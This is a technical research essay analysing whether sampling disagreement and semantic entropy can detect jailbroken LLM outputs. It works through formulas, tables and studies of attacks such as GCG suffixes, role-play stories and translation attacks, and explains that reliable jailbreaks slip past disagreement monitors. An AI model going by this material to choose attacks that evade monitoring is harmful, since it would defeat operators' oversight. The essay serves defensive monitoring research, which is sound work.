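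Drawing more samples estimates *H* more precisely but does not remove the symmetry. Other measures of stance have the same problem. Disagreement with the majority is the smaller of π and 1 − π, and the mean pairwise distance is 2π(1 − π) when similarities are either 0 or 1. A SelfCheckGPT-style score gives a harmful answer a score of about 1 − π, which is lowest for the most reliable jailbreaks.

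A monitor could use a classifier to identify which group of answers complies with the request, but the same classifier could judge the one answer the user is about to receive. Extra samples would then help only if the classifier makes mistakes on single answers, or if the operator also wants to know about jailbreak attempts that failed this time.

The effect of the blind spot can be calculated for a simple system that draws five answers, delivers one, and flags the exchange if any two differ in stance. A harmful answer reaches the user unflagged only when all five comply. If each answer complies independently with probability π, that happens with probability π⁵, and the chance of a flag is 1 − π⁵ − (1 − π)⁵. The figures below are calculated from these formulas, not measured.

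| Compliance probability π | Stance entropy | Chance of a flag | Chance of an unflagged harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 41% | 0.00001 |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 83% | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 94% | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 83% | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 41% | 0.59 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 23% | 0.77 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 5% | 0.95 |

The rule works very well against an unreliable jailbreak. With no monitor, a prompt with a π of 0.5 produces a harmful answer half the time, and the rule reduces that to about one time in 32. At a π of 0.95, the rule reduces the chance only from 0.95 to 0.77, so an attacker who knows of the rule has a reason to prefer reliable prompts. Reducing the chance of an unflagged harmful answer to below 5% would take many more samples, 59 when π is 0.95 and 299 when π is 0.99.

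The independence assumption is reasonable if the system generates each answer from scratch with its own random numbers. If the samples share a chain of reasoning, the assumption fails and they will agree more often than the formula predicts.

### Disagreement over plain harmful requests

Larsen tested plain harmful requests from HarmBench and a similar collection called AdvBench, and the results illustrate the low end of this curve. For each model, the table gives the share of requests whose label (refusal, partial answer or compliance) changed at least once, first across all 20 answers and then across the five seeds at a single temperature.

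| Model | All 20 answers | *T* = 0 | *T* = 0.3 | *T* = 0.7 | *T* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% |

The last column shows what a monitor would flag if it sampled five answers at a temperature of 1 and flagged any request whose answers had different labels. It would detect attempts poorly, missing at least three-quarters of the harmful requests. If the goal were to detect harmful outputs, it would be right not to flag most of those requests, because the models refused in 79% to 93% of their answers.

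Larsen measures stability as the share of a request's answers that carry its most common label. Average stability across requests fell from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1. Although answers disagreed more at temperature 1, compliance was lowest there, at 3.0%, possibly because the answers became less coherent.

Within each model, requests that drew more compliance were also less stable, with a rank correlation between compliance and stability of −0.47 to −0.70. The models complied with nearly all of these plain requests less than half the time, and in that range disagreement, measured by entropy, has to rise with compliance. The correlation is therefore not evidence that disagreement tracks danger. Reliable jailbreaks get compliance more than half the time, and in that range disagreement should fall as compliance rises.

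The subject of a request made a large difference to how much its answers disagreed. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label.

| Subject | Requests | Mean stability | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 112 | 0.57 | 89% |
| Misinformation | 30 | 0.82 | 20% |
| Hacking | 118 | 0.86 | 22% |
| Self-harm | 15 | 0.99 | 0% |

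Copyright requests also had the highest compliance rate, 46%. Larsen's explanation is that safety training gives clear guidance about self-harm but much less about whether reproducing a song or a book passage is harmful. The self-harm group is small and sorting requests by keyword is crude, but the contrast is large enough to matter. A monitor that reacts to disagreement would mostly flag requests where the line between harmful and harmless is unclear, and these aren't necessarily the most dangerous. A classifier that used only surface features of the request, such as word length and the number of sensitive terms, identified the unstable requests with an AUROC of 0.73, so some of the instability can be predicted without sampling.

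Much of the disagreement involved partial answers. On average across the models, the label changed at least once for 24.9% of requests. That share drops to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. An operator who wants to react only when some answers comply fully and others do not would therefore see fewer than half as many flags.

Five or twenty answers can also miss rare compliance. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 plain AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open model. None of these succeeded in their main benchmark. When they sampled 100 answers to each request at a temperature of 0.8, a judge model found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. If a model complies with a request 1% of the time, 100 answers would include at least one success 63% of the time, but five answers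 would disagree only 5% of the time. Some of the successes may also be the judge's errors, since it had 100 chances to make one on each request. A judge that wrongly called one harmless answer in 200 harmful would find a false success for 39% of requests.

### How repeatable are successful jailbreaks?

The value of a stance monitor depends on where successful jailbreaks fall on the entropy curve. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), text prompts that had worked once worked again only about 30% of the time at a temperature of 1, which is favourable for the monitor because a π of 0.3 is close to the curve's peak. At temperature zero, most of the prompts either always worked or always failed. However, the prompts came from a search that needs only one success, so it picks up many that worked by luck.

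Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at Qualcomm, found that randomness in the judge can make jailbreaks look unreliable. They ran four attacks on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and used Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, as the judge. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 of their configurations. The success rate of PAIR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The fall disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so the judge's randomness had caused all of it. The judge was repeatedly rating an answer the model had already written, so its verdicts are weak evidence of whether the model would comply a second time.

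A monitor that uses a judge model to label stances can find disagreement among identical answers if the judge's own verdicts vary. With a judge at temperature 1, the measured success of Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, was 32% when ten verdicts had to agree, compared with 86% for a judge at temperature zero. If the judge calls a borderline answer harmful half the time, five copies of that answer will receive mixed labels 94% of the time. Larsen found milder noise of this kind. Claude 3.5 Haiku, at its default temperature, gave different labels to 0.4% of pairs of identical answers from Llama 3.1 8B and to 3.6% of pairs from Qwen2.5 7B.

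Monteuuis and colleagues also derive the probability that *k* independent attempts all succeed. It is *p*ᵏ for one prompt with success probability *p*, and the average of *p*ᵏ for a set of prompts. This average can be far larger than the result of averaging *p* first and then raising it to the power *k*. If half of a set of jailbreaks always work and the other half never do, the average *p* is 0.5. For five attempts, using that average in the formula gives a 3% chance that a harmful answer gets through unflagged, but the true figure is 50%.

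Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured how success rates vary from one request to another. They attacked two models with 159 HarmBench requests and made 10,000 attempts on each. They then fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. When both are below 1, the curve piles up at the two ends, so most requests succeed either almost never or almost always. For a beta distribution, the average of π⁵ is

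[α / (α + β)] × [(α + 1) / (α + β + 1)] × … × [(α + 4) / (α + β + 4)]

Applying this formula to four of their fits, all judged by the HarmBench classifier, lets us estimate what the five-sample rule would miss. ADV-LLM is a model trained to write attack text, Jailbreak-R1 is a reasoning model that rewrites requests, and text augmentation randomly changes letters.

| Attack and target | α | β | Mean success rate | All five succeed | Share of harmful answers missed |
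|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text augmentation, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 14.31 | 0.05 | 0.00005 | 0.1% |
| Jailbreak-R1, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.99 | 3.94 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 4% |
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 48% |
| ADV-LLM, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.44 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 51% |

Jailbreak-R1 and ADV-LLM have similar average success rates against GPT-4.1-mini, but the rule would miss 4% of the harmful answers Jailbreak-R1 elicits and about half of those ADV-LLM elicits. Jailbreak-R1 succeeds some of the time on many requests. ADV-LLM succeeds nearly always on some requests and almost never on others, so the model's answers to the same request seldom disagree.

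These estimates probably overstate how well the monitor would work. In Feng and colleagues' tests, each attempt used a newly drawn attack prompt, so the success rate for a request is an average over many prompts. A monitor samples answers to one prompt, and the rates for single prompts must vary at least as much as their averages do. More variation at the same mean tends to give more prompts success rates near 1, where the rule fails. The beta curve also fitted only nine of the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge well, and Feng and colleagues attribute the poor fits partly to an unusual number of requests with success rates near 0 or 1. Neither target is a current frontier model, and stronger safety training could shift the distribution towards refusal.

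### Invented answers

The answers could also disagree in content. A jailbroken model may comply every time but give different answers because it is making the content up. In that case, grouping answers by content might catch jailbreaks that work reliably, which a measure of stance (whether the model complies or refuses) misses.

There is good evidence that jailbroken models often give worthless answers. In *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that many apparent jailbreaks are hallucinations. Some answers argue against the harmful request while seeming to accept it, and others drift to another subject, are incoherent, or give wrong instructions. In one example, a model asked about a step in making a bomb gave a definite temperature. An existing evaluator counted the answer as a success, although the temperature contradicted the researchers' reference. In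 *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used factual questions to test models' harmful knowledge separately from the jailbreak. Models with high jailbreak success rates did not necessarily have the corresponding knowledge, and automatic judges tended to react to toxic wording.

Translation attacks can produce many answers that neither refuse nor comply. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues put harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and translated the replies back. A search for refusal phrases counted 144 of 150 cases as successes, while a judge model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing counted 4. In 31 of the 50 final answers from one model, Vicuna, the model had only translated the request back into English. A monitor that sorts answers only into refusal and compliance would have to misclassify these.

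How much a jailbreak damages the answer depends on the method. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this with questions that have known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse mathematics and biology questions, or reworded mathematics problems so that they sounded harmful, and then used eight attacks to get answers. The "tax" is the fraction of the original accuracy that is lost:

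tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after jailbreak) / accuracy before

where the accuracy after the jailbreak counts only questions that the model did not refuse. The tax reached 92% for some attacks that rewrite the request, such as PAIR. It was close to zero for many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of an assistant answering forbidden questions. Invention is therefore common but not a necessary part of a jailbreak.

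*Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from models that researchers jailbroke by retraining them rather than by changing the prompt. After reinforcement learning, these models gave answers that looked compliant whether or not they could do what the user asked, and they almost always made up information when asked about things that do not exist. Fifty more training steps that rewarded the models for saying they could not complete a request made them invent information much less often, but they still complied with harmful requests about as much as before.

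Inaccurate answers do not always disagree, either. Tan and colleagues describe self-consistent errors, in which a model makes the same mistake in every sample. Nikolić and colleagues measured accuracy, not agreement between repeated answers. Invented answers would plausibly disagree with each other, but this needs direct tests of semantic entropy on jailbreaks.

Even if the step holds, a monitor that measures content disagreement would flag the wrong cases. Suppose an attacker uses a reliable jailbreak to ask for one fact, such as the dose at which a drug becomes lethal. If the model knows the dose, it will give the same figure ten times, and the correct answer will pass with a score of zero. If it doesn't know, it will guess, and the monitor will flag the differing answers even though they are of little use to the attacker. Open-ended requests, such as one for a fraudulent email, avoid this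 problem because the answers differ however much the model knows, but a harmless request for a poem scores just as high.

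## Does semantic entropy detect jailbreaks when it is tested?

In the most direct test of semantic entropy as a jailbreak detector, it missed 85% to 98% of harmful prompts. *The Consistency Confound* reported this result in 2025 at Agents4Science, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes how the paper came about and what its reviewers thought. Most of the misses were probably refusals, which a monitor for harmful outputs should let pass, so the result may not rule out the method.

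### An experiment run by AI agents

Trehan and Chopra wanted to know how much of a research project AI could carry out alone. They built six agents on Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose ideas, plan experiments and judge the results, and used Claude Code to write the software and the papers. Of the four projects they attempted, only the jailbreak detector produced a finished paper. They had picked it largely because it was easy to run, since it didn't require training new models.

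The agents theorized that a jailbreak sets safety training against instruction-following. One of their examples asks for a napalm recipe in the form of a grandmother's story. They expected five sampled answers to such a prompt to include refusals, compliance and hedges, which would give high semantic entropy. Their detector grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, whereas Farquhar and colleagues group them by two-way entailment. The agents tested it on Llama and Qwen models with prompts from HarmBench and from JailbreakBench, which includes both harmful and harmless requests.

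The original plan predicted that semantic entropy would beat a simpler measure of consistency by at least 0.1 in AUROC, and that it would separate harmful prompts from difficult harmless ones with an AUROC above 0.85. The first experiment failed. The agent responsible for revisions then changed the question from whether semantic entropy detects jailbreaks to why it doesn't, and the agents wrote new hypotheses that predicted failure. They already knew the first result when they wrote these, so the later confirmation on JailbreakBench is weaker evidence than it would have been if the hypotheses had come first.

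Simpler measures consistently did better than semantic entropy. The revised plan names two, the variance of the answers' embeddings and BERTScore, which compares two texts by matching the embeddings of their words. Like semantic entropy, both compare sampled answers with each other, so their better results are evidence against semantic entropy's way of grouping answers more than against comparing answers in general.

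The paper also reports that the detector is extremely sensitive to its settings. The agents had predicted that performance would collapse if the clustering threshold τ rose from 0.1 to 0.2, or if the number of samples *N* rose from 5 to 10. Values of τ this low are presumably cosine distances, so raising τ would merge more answers and lower the entropy. An operator could not rely on a detector that needs such exact tuning, especially against attacks that were not available during tuning.

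AI did nearly all of the work on the paper. On the conference's scale, Trehan and Chopra put its share at 95% or more for experimental design, analysis and writing, and at 50% to 95% for the hypotheses. People still had to intervene. The agents missed degenerate outputs and statistically insignificant results, and their first draft understated the study's limitations. At one stage the software also ignored the field that holds the context for some HarmBench prompts. The paper passed the conference's code audit, but these problems are a reason to treat the exact percentages in its results with caution.

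Three AI reviewers scored the paper 4, 4 and 6, and a human reviewer gave it a 4. Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* (2025) defines 1 as a strong reject and 6 as a strong accept. The reviewers liked the clear negative result but objected that the detector was a non-standard variant of semantic entropy. One AI reviewer doubted the calibration procedure and noted that the paper didn't compare the detector with any that use the content of the answers. The human reviewer wanted tests against stronger defences. The agents had originally planned a comparison with WildGuard, a trained safety classifier, but dropped it when they revised the plan.

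The calibration objection matters because a false-negative rate means little without the matching false-positive rate. A detector that flagged 5% of all exchanges at random would miss 95% of the harmful ones, which is within the range the paper reports. If the agents chose a threshold that allowed very few false alarms, a false-negative rate of 85% could be better than guessing.

### Were the misses really misses?

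The paper attributes 73% to 97% of the misses to a "consistency confound". Well-trained models refuse harmful prompts in nearly the same words each time, so the sampled answers fall into one or two groups, the entropy is close to zero, and the detector classifies the prompt as safe.

This explanation is plausible, but the percentages support it less than they seem to. In the revised plan, a miss counted as an example of the confound if more than 60% of the answers were duplicates and the answers formed no more than two groups. Misses have low entropy by definition, which nearly always means few groups, so the second condition was almost certain to be met. The criterion also measures only how similar the answers are, so five nearly identical harmful answers would meet it as easily as five refusals would.

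A more basic problem with the test is that the prompts were probably not jailbreaks. The plans describe separating JailbreakBench's harmful prompts from its harmless ones, then repeating the test on HarmBench requests that come with a passage of context. Only one of the original hypotheses involved an attack method. It predicted that semantic entropy would cut the success rate of Tree of Attacks, an automated jailbreak, by at least 25 percentage points, but the agents dropped it when they revised the plan.

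Plain harmful requests seldom create the conflict that the theory depends on. Larsen's models, three of them from the Llama and Qwen families, usually refused such requests, so we would expect uniform refusals. To test the theory, the agents would have needed prompts that sometimes overcome the model's training, such as the unreliable jailbreaks from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*.

All the misses are errors for attempt detection, but those that were refusals are correct results for harmful-output detection. If the paper is right that 73% to 97% of the misses were refusals, then combining the extremes of the two ranges leaves between 3 and 26 other misses per 100 harmful prompts. Only those could be harmful answers that the detector let through, and some of them may have been harmless too. The paper's headline figure is therefore very weak evidence about harmful-output detection.

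By the same reasoning, a monitor that flagged low entropy instead of high entropy might have worked better. If harmful prompts get short, uniform refusals and harmless prompts get long, varied answers, low entropy indicates a harmful prompt. Such a monitor might do well at attempt detection on this data, but only by recognising refusals, which a search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" could do from one answer. It would also miss every jailbreak that made the model give varied harmful answers.

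Another way to deal with uniform refusals is to give the detector information about safety as well as disagreement. In *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes*, Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) weight semantic entropy by safety and train probes to estimate jailbreak likelihood before the model writes anything. Even if this method works, it would not show that disagreement alone is enough, because the detector also uses safety information.

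### Does stronger safety training make detection worse?

The Agents4Science paper is titled *The Consistency Confound: Why Stronger Alignment Can Break Black-Box Jailbreak Detection*. In the shorter version of *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, posted on LessWrong, Trehan and Chopra write, without the "can", that "stronger alignment makes detection worse". The claim began as the agents' last revised hypothesis, which predicted that semantic entropy would have a lower AUROC on Qwen2.5-72B than on smaller models, while the simpler measures would do as well as before.

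Even a clear result on that hypothesis would not have established the claim, because a 72-billion-parameter model differs from a smaller one in knowledge, fluency and much else besides safety training. The paper's abstract reports no comparison between strongly and weakly aligned models, and supports the claim only with the argument that alignment makes outputs more predictable. To test the claim properly, researchers would give one base model different amounts of safety training, attack each version with the same jailbreaks, and label every sampled answer.

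There is better evidence that training makes answers more uniform in general. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, a set designed to elicit common misconceptions. When Liu grouped the answers by their overlapping pairs of characters, all ten fell into one group for 40% of the questions. Grouping them by embeddings raised this to 79%. Semantic entropy is zero when all the answers are in one group, so it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones on those questions.

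To find the cause, Liu compared models before and after training on 200 of the questions:

| Model | Stage of training | Questions with only one group |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | Base model | 1.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | After instruction and preference training | 28.5% |
| Mistral 7B / Zephyr | Base model | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B / Zephyr | After training on example answers | 1.5% |
| Mistral 7B / Zephyr | After preference training | 4.0% |
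| Llama 3.1 8B / Tulu 3 | Base model | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B / Tulu 3 | After training on example answers | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B / Tulu 3 | After preference training and reinforcement learning | 0.5% |

The preference training used direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The effect is large for Qwen3 and tiny for Tulu 3, so it depends heavily on how developers train a model. Raising the temperature helped only a little. In a smaller test at a temperature of 1.5, the answers to 38% of questions still fell into a single group.

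The effect on long answers is less certain. When Liu raised the length limit from 40 to 200 tokens in a test on 50 questions, the share of questions whose sampled answers all fell into one group dropped from 32% to 8%. But Liu also reports a share of 33.5% at 200 tokens on 200 questions. If the lower figure is more accurate, uniformity would be a smaller problem for detecting jailbreaks that produce pages of instructions.

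Liu's questions are factual and harmless, so the results show that answers to harmless questions can become more uniform, but not what happens to jailbroken answers. A jailbreak monitor's AUROC depends on both. Training that makes a model answer ordinary questions more consistently should reduce false alarms, and a prompt that still produces disagreement would then stand out more. But if training also makes jailbroken answers uniform, it removes the disagreement that the monitor detects.

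Liu's results help explain why the agents' detector was so sensitive to τ. With the same cut-off, one embedding model put all the answers to a question in one group for 78% of questions, and another did so for 92%. Changing the embedding model could therefore substantially change the number of zero scores, even if the answers stayed the same.

Some training aims directly at consistency. Irpan, Turner and colleagues train a model to respond to a jailbreak as it would to the same request without the jailbreak text, and they report that this made models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash more robust. If the model always refuses the plain request, successful training should make it always refuse the jailbreak too. This is good for safety, but it leaves fewer attempts that a disagreement monitor can detect. Nobody knows whether the jailbreaks that still succeed after such training work reliably or only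 occasionally, and a disagreement monitor could catch only the unreliable ones.

### Luo and Gowda's comparison on small models

In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) compared an inconsistency detector with a content-based one, a comparison the agents' reviewers had asked for. They drew one to five answers per prompt from four small models: DistilGPT-2, two Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters), and a Gemma model. The prompts came from JailbreakBench and, like the agents' prompts, appear to have been plain requests. The labels came from simple rules for detecting refusals and harmful or instruction-like text.

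The content detector gives a word more weight the more often it appears in an answer and the less common it is in other answers. A logistic regression turns these weights into a score. The inconsistency detector is a simplified version of *NegBLEURT Forest* (2025), which looks for semantic differences between answers and flags unusual cases.

These are the word-frequency detector's results with three samples per prompt. PR-AUC is the area under the precision–recall curve, roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A detector that guessed at random would have a PR-AUC about equal to the share of positive cases.

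| | DistilGPT-2 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Successful harmful outputs | 16 | 4 |
| AUROC | 0.702 | 0.670 |
| PR-AUC | 0.180 | 0.051 |

The PR-AUCs show that most flags would be wrong, even though the two AUROCs look respectable. Harmful outputs made up about 2% of the Gemma cases, so guessing would give a PR-AUC of about 0.02. The measured 0.051 is better than that but of little practical use.

Luo and Gowda describe the inconsistency detector's results without giving figures. It had higher recall than the word-frequency detector but produced so many false positives that its precision was consistently low. They attribute the false positives to ordinary variation among harmless answers, which became the main source of disagreement once harmful outputs were rare. The harmless poems in the earlier example pose the same problem. Without figures, we can't tell which detector would catch more jailbreaks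 at the same false-positive rate.

The study is also too small to support firm conclusions. The four successes on Gemma were 2% of cases, which implies about 200 cases in total. A standard approximation gives the AUROC of 0.670 a 95% interval from about 0.38 to 0.96, which includes both guessing and near-perfect detection. A version of the word-frequency detector that Luo and Gowda trained on DistilGPT-2 scored higher on Gemma, at 0.82, but with so few successes the difference could easily be due to chance.

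DistilGPT-2 is also a poor test of the theory because it is a small text predictor with no safety training, so disagreement among its answers can't come from a conflict between safety and instruction-following. Gemma has safety training, but four successes are too few to show whether its answers to harmful prompts disagree more than its answers to harmless ones.

The word-frequency detector also had weaknesses. None of its 50 strongest signs of a jailbreak was a word for something harmful, and about a third were phrases common in instructions, such as "start by" and "here are". It flagged a refusal to write a threatening message because the refusal also listed sources of help. Only 3 of DistilGPT-2's 16 successful outputs contained one of the typical instruction phrases. Even if semantic entropy beat a content detector this crude, it might be of no use next to a modern safety classifier.

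### Flagging any harmful sample

Luo and Gowda's more useful contribution is a different way to use several answers, which is to count an exchange as unsafe if any of the sampled answers is harmful. The measured rate of harmful behaviour rose with the number of samples, with most of the increase by the third, and they recommend three samples for auditing a model.

The rule can be compared with a measure of disagreement on the same samples. At compliance probability π, with *n* answers and a perfect judge, the chance of a flag is

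any harmful sample: 1 − (1 − π)ⁿ

any disagreement: 1 − (1 − π)ⁿ − πⁿ

The formulas differ only by πⁿ, the chance that every answer is harmful. The any-harmful-sample rule therefore flags everything that the disagreement rule flags, plus the unanimous successes. With three samples, the calculated figures are:

| Compliance probability | Any harmful sample | Any disagreement | Delivered answer is harmful |
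|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 27% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 27% | 90% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The rules are almost identical for weak jailbreaks, but the any-harmful-sample rule is far better for strong ones. If a monitor already has a judge to sort answers by stance, it gains nothing by measuring their disagreement instead of checking whether any of them is harmful. Disagreement could still be useful without such a judge, but the monitor then has to compare the content of the answers, and harmless variation becomes the main difficulty.

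Larsen's data allow the same comparison on real answers. The data cover 3,504 pairs of a request and a model, and Larsen found at least one fully compliant answer in 454 of them.

| Rule applied to the 20 answers | Pairs flagged |
|---|---|
| At least one answer fully complies | 13.0% |
| Some answers fully comply and others do not | 11.4% |
| The labels (refusal, partial answer, compliance) differ at all | 24.9% |

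The gap between the first two rows implies that the model complied all 20 times in about 55 pairs. A disagreement monitor would miss these pairs, which account for roughly a quarter of all the fully compliant answers. Reliable jailbreaks would produce more such pairs than these plain requests did. If the monitor counts every change of label (last row), it also flags too many pairs, nearly twice as many as the any-harmful-sample rule, and still misses the 55.

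Three samples would often include no harmful answer when a model seldom complies with a request. If it complies once in 20 answers, three samples include a harmful one only 14% of the time. For 69% of the 454 pairs, however, Larsen expected the first compliant answer within five tries.

The any-harmful-sample rule measures what a model can be made to do, which isn't quite what a runtime monitor should measure. At a compliance probability of 0.1, the rule flags 27% of exchanges, but the user would have received a harmful answer in only 10%, so nearly two-thirds of the flags would stop a refusal. An operator looking for jailbreak attempts may want those flags, but a perfect judge could detect harmful output from the delivered answer alone.

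Extra samples help more when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose a jailbreak always works but the judge misses one harmful answer in five. A judge that reads only the delivered answer lets 20% of the harmful answers through. If the judge's errors are independent, the any-harmful-sample rule with three samples lets through only 0.8%. The disagreement rule would let through 52%, and it would catch the other 48% only because the judge mislabeled some of the harmful samples as harmless. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent, since wording that causes a judge to miss one harmful answer will often appear in the others.

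False alarms also accumulate as more answers are sampled. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers would flag 5.9% of harmless prompts after three samples, under either rule. In the plain-request experiment by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, every request had at least one answer, out of 100, that contained no listed refusal phrase, so a phrase-matching judge counted all 50 requests as successes. When the researchers read the answers, they found a success for only about 42% of the requests. Some of the answers without refusal phrases were incoherent.

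### Partial safe answers

Nobody appears to have published a test of semantic entropy against jailbreaks of a current frontier model. Results from small open models may not carry over, partly because developers now train some frontier models for "safe completion", which means giving as much help as is safe instead of simply refusing or complying. Wang (2026), in *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception*, reports that such models can still leak harmful information.

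Safe completion could produce disagreement without any danger. Take the earlier request for a way to defraud an online shop. Suppose that five of ten sampled answers explain in general terms how shops detect fraud, three describe how to dispute a charge, and two refuse. The discrete semantic entropy is

*H* = −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 1.03 nats

None of these answers is harmful, yet their score is higher than the 0.90 for the earlier set, in which three answers explained how to commit the fraud. Safe answers that varied this much would weaken the consistency confound. They would help with attempt detection if ordinary prompts still produced less disagreement, but they would cause more false alarms in harmful-output detection.

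Larsen's results suggest that partial answers do not always add disagreement. Gemma 3 12B gave partial answers 14.4% of the time, compared with 6.5% for Qwen3 8B, but Gemma's labels changed for fewer requests. A model can give partial answers consistently, and a monitor that groups answers by stance would count those answers as agreeing. With only two models to compare, the difference could have many other causes.

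Partial answers are also hard to label. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled 3,954 answers from two of Larsen's models as partial, but Llama 3.1 70B agreed on only 1,842 of them (47%) and labeled another 1,580 as refusals. When Larsen kept only the answers on which both judges agreed, the share of requests with changing labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Some of the variation this removed may have been real, because judges are most likely to disagree about borderline answers.

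Leaks of the kind Wang describes are even harder for a disagreement monitor to detect. If one of the five general explanations of fraud detection included a detail that a fraudster could use, a monitor that groups answers by stance would still group that explanation with the other four, and the score would stay at 1.03. A monitor that groups by content might separate it, but a harmless detail could produce the same score. Telling the two cases apart would require checking whether the detail is dangerous.

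## Does altering the prompt between samples give a better signal?

Drawing several answers to one prompt measures how evenly the model splits between refusing and complying. A jailbreak that works every time produces no split, so resampling misses it. If the monitor makes small changes to the prompt before each sample, it also measures how easily a change of wording changes the model's behavior. A jailbreak that works every time as written may still fail once a few of its characters change.

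Both properties affect the answers to altered copies of a prompt. Suppose copy *j* has compliance probability π*ⱼ*, and the average over the copies is *m*. If the monitor draws one answer per copy, the variance in stance has two parts:

*m*(1 − *m*) = average of π*ⱼ*(1 − π*ⱼ*) + variance of π*ⱼ*

The average on the right measures indecision, and the variance measures fragility. Four invented prompts show how they can come apart.

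| Prompt | As written | Altered copies | Indecision | Fragility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A story that the model always accepts | Complies every time | All comply | 0 | 0 |
| A prompt that works half the time, however worded | Complies half the time | Each complies half the time | 0.25 | 0 |
| A string that half of the alterations break | Complies every time | Half comply, half refuse | 0 | 0.25 |
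| A string that every alteration breaks | Complies every time | All refuse | 0 | 0 |

Resampling the original prompt can detect a jailbreak that works half the time. Altering the prompt between samples can also detect an adversarial string that works every time but fails under half of the alterations. If every alteration breaks the string, the model refuses every altered copy and its answers no longer disagree. A monitor can catch that case only if it treats unanimous refusal as a warning or compares the answers to the altered copies with the answer to the original. Neither method detects a story that jailbreaks the model every time, even when altered. Altering prompts can also cause false alarms, because models sometimes answer one paraphrase of a harmless question and refuse another.

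### Which jailbreaks are fragile?

The clearest examples come from GCG, an attack that appends a string of characters to a harmful request and adjusts the string by computer search until the model complies. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, estimate that finding one string takes about 256,000 queries. Characters are chosen for their effect on the model rather than their meaning, so the string tends to depend on its exact spelling. GCG strings succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna, but changing 10% of a string's characters reduced success to below 1% for some kinds of random edit. Robey and colleagues call a string *k*-unstable if changing *k* or more of its characters makes the attack fail and changing fewer does not.

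A jailbreak that relies on a persuasive story doesn't depend on exact spelling. If a prompt casts the model as a novelist, a typo won't change that role, and a paraphrase may not either. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Jailguard* in which a story writer asks how a character could carry valuables across a border without arousing suspicion. Models tend to treat this as an ordinary question, so it got past both their own detector and SmoothLLM.

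A newer defence, *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), has the same weakness. It breaks a prompt into a structured summary, rebuilds the prompt from the summary alone, and checks whether anything important is missing. It also checks the original prompt for harmful intent. Together, the two checks cut the success rate of one random-search attack on Qwen2.5 72B from 83% to zero, but DAN role-play prompts still succeeded 24.9% of the time, down from 42.8%.

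Heavier changes to the prompt can expose some fluent jailbreaks. When Zhang and colleagues translated prompts into another language and back, the answers diverged enough to expose 90% of attacks based on human-written templates. Replacing words with synonyms exposed 97% of the attacks from Tree of Attacks. However, the detector also flagged 21% of harmless prompts with translation and 28% with synonyms. A monitor that alters prompts more strongly will therefore catch more fluent attacks but also raise more false alarms.

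### Voting over altered copies

SmoothLLM, the defence that Robey and colleagues built on the fragility of GCG strings, makes *N* copies of a prompt and randomly changes a set percentage of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a judge labels each answer as jailbroken or not. SmoothLLM then returns a random answer from the majority side. If each copy independently breaks the attack with probability α, the vote stops the attack with probability

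Σ C(*N*, *t*) α*ᵗ* (1 − α)*ᴺ*⁻*ᵗ*

where C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*, and the sum runs from *t* = *N*/2, rounded up, to *N*. With ten copies, the vote stops 99% of attacks that break in four copies out of five, but only 3% of attacks that break in one copy out of five. Voting therefore makes a fragile attack much weaker and a sturdy one slightly stronger.

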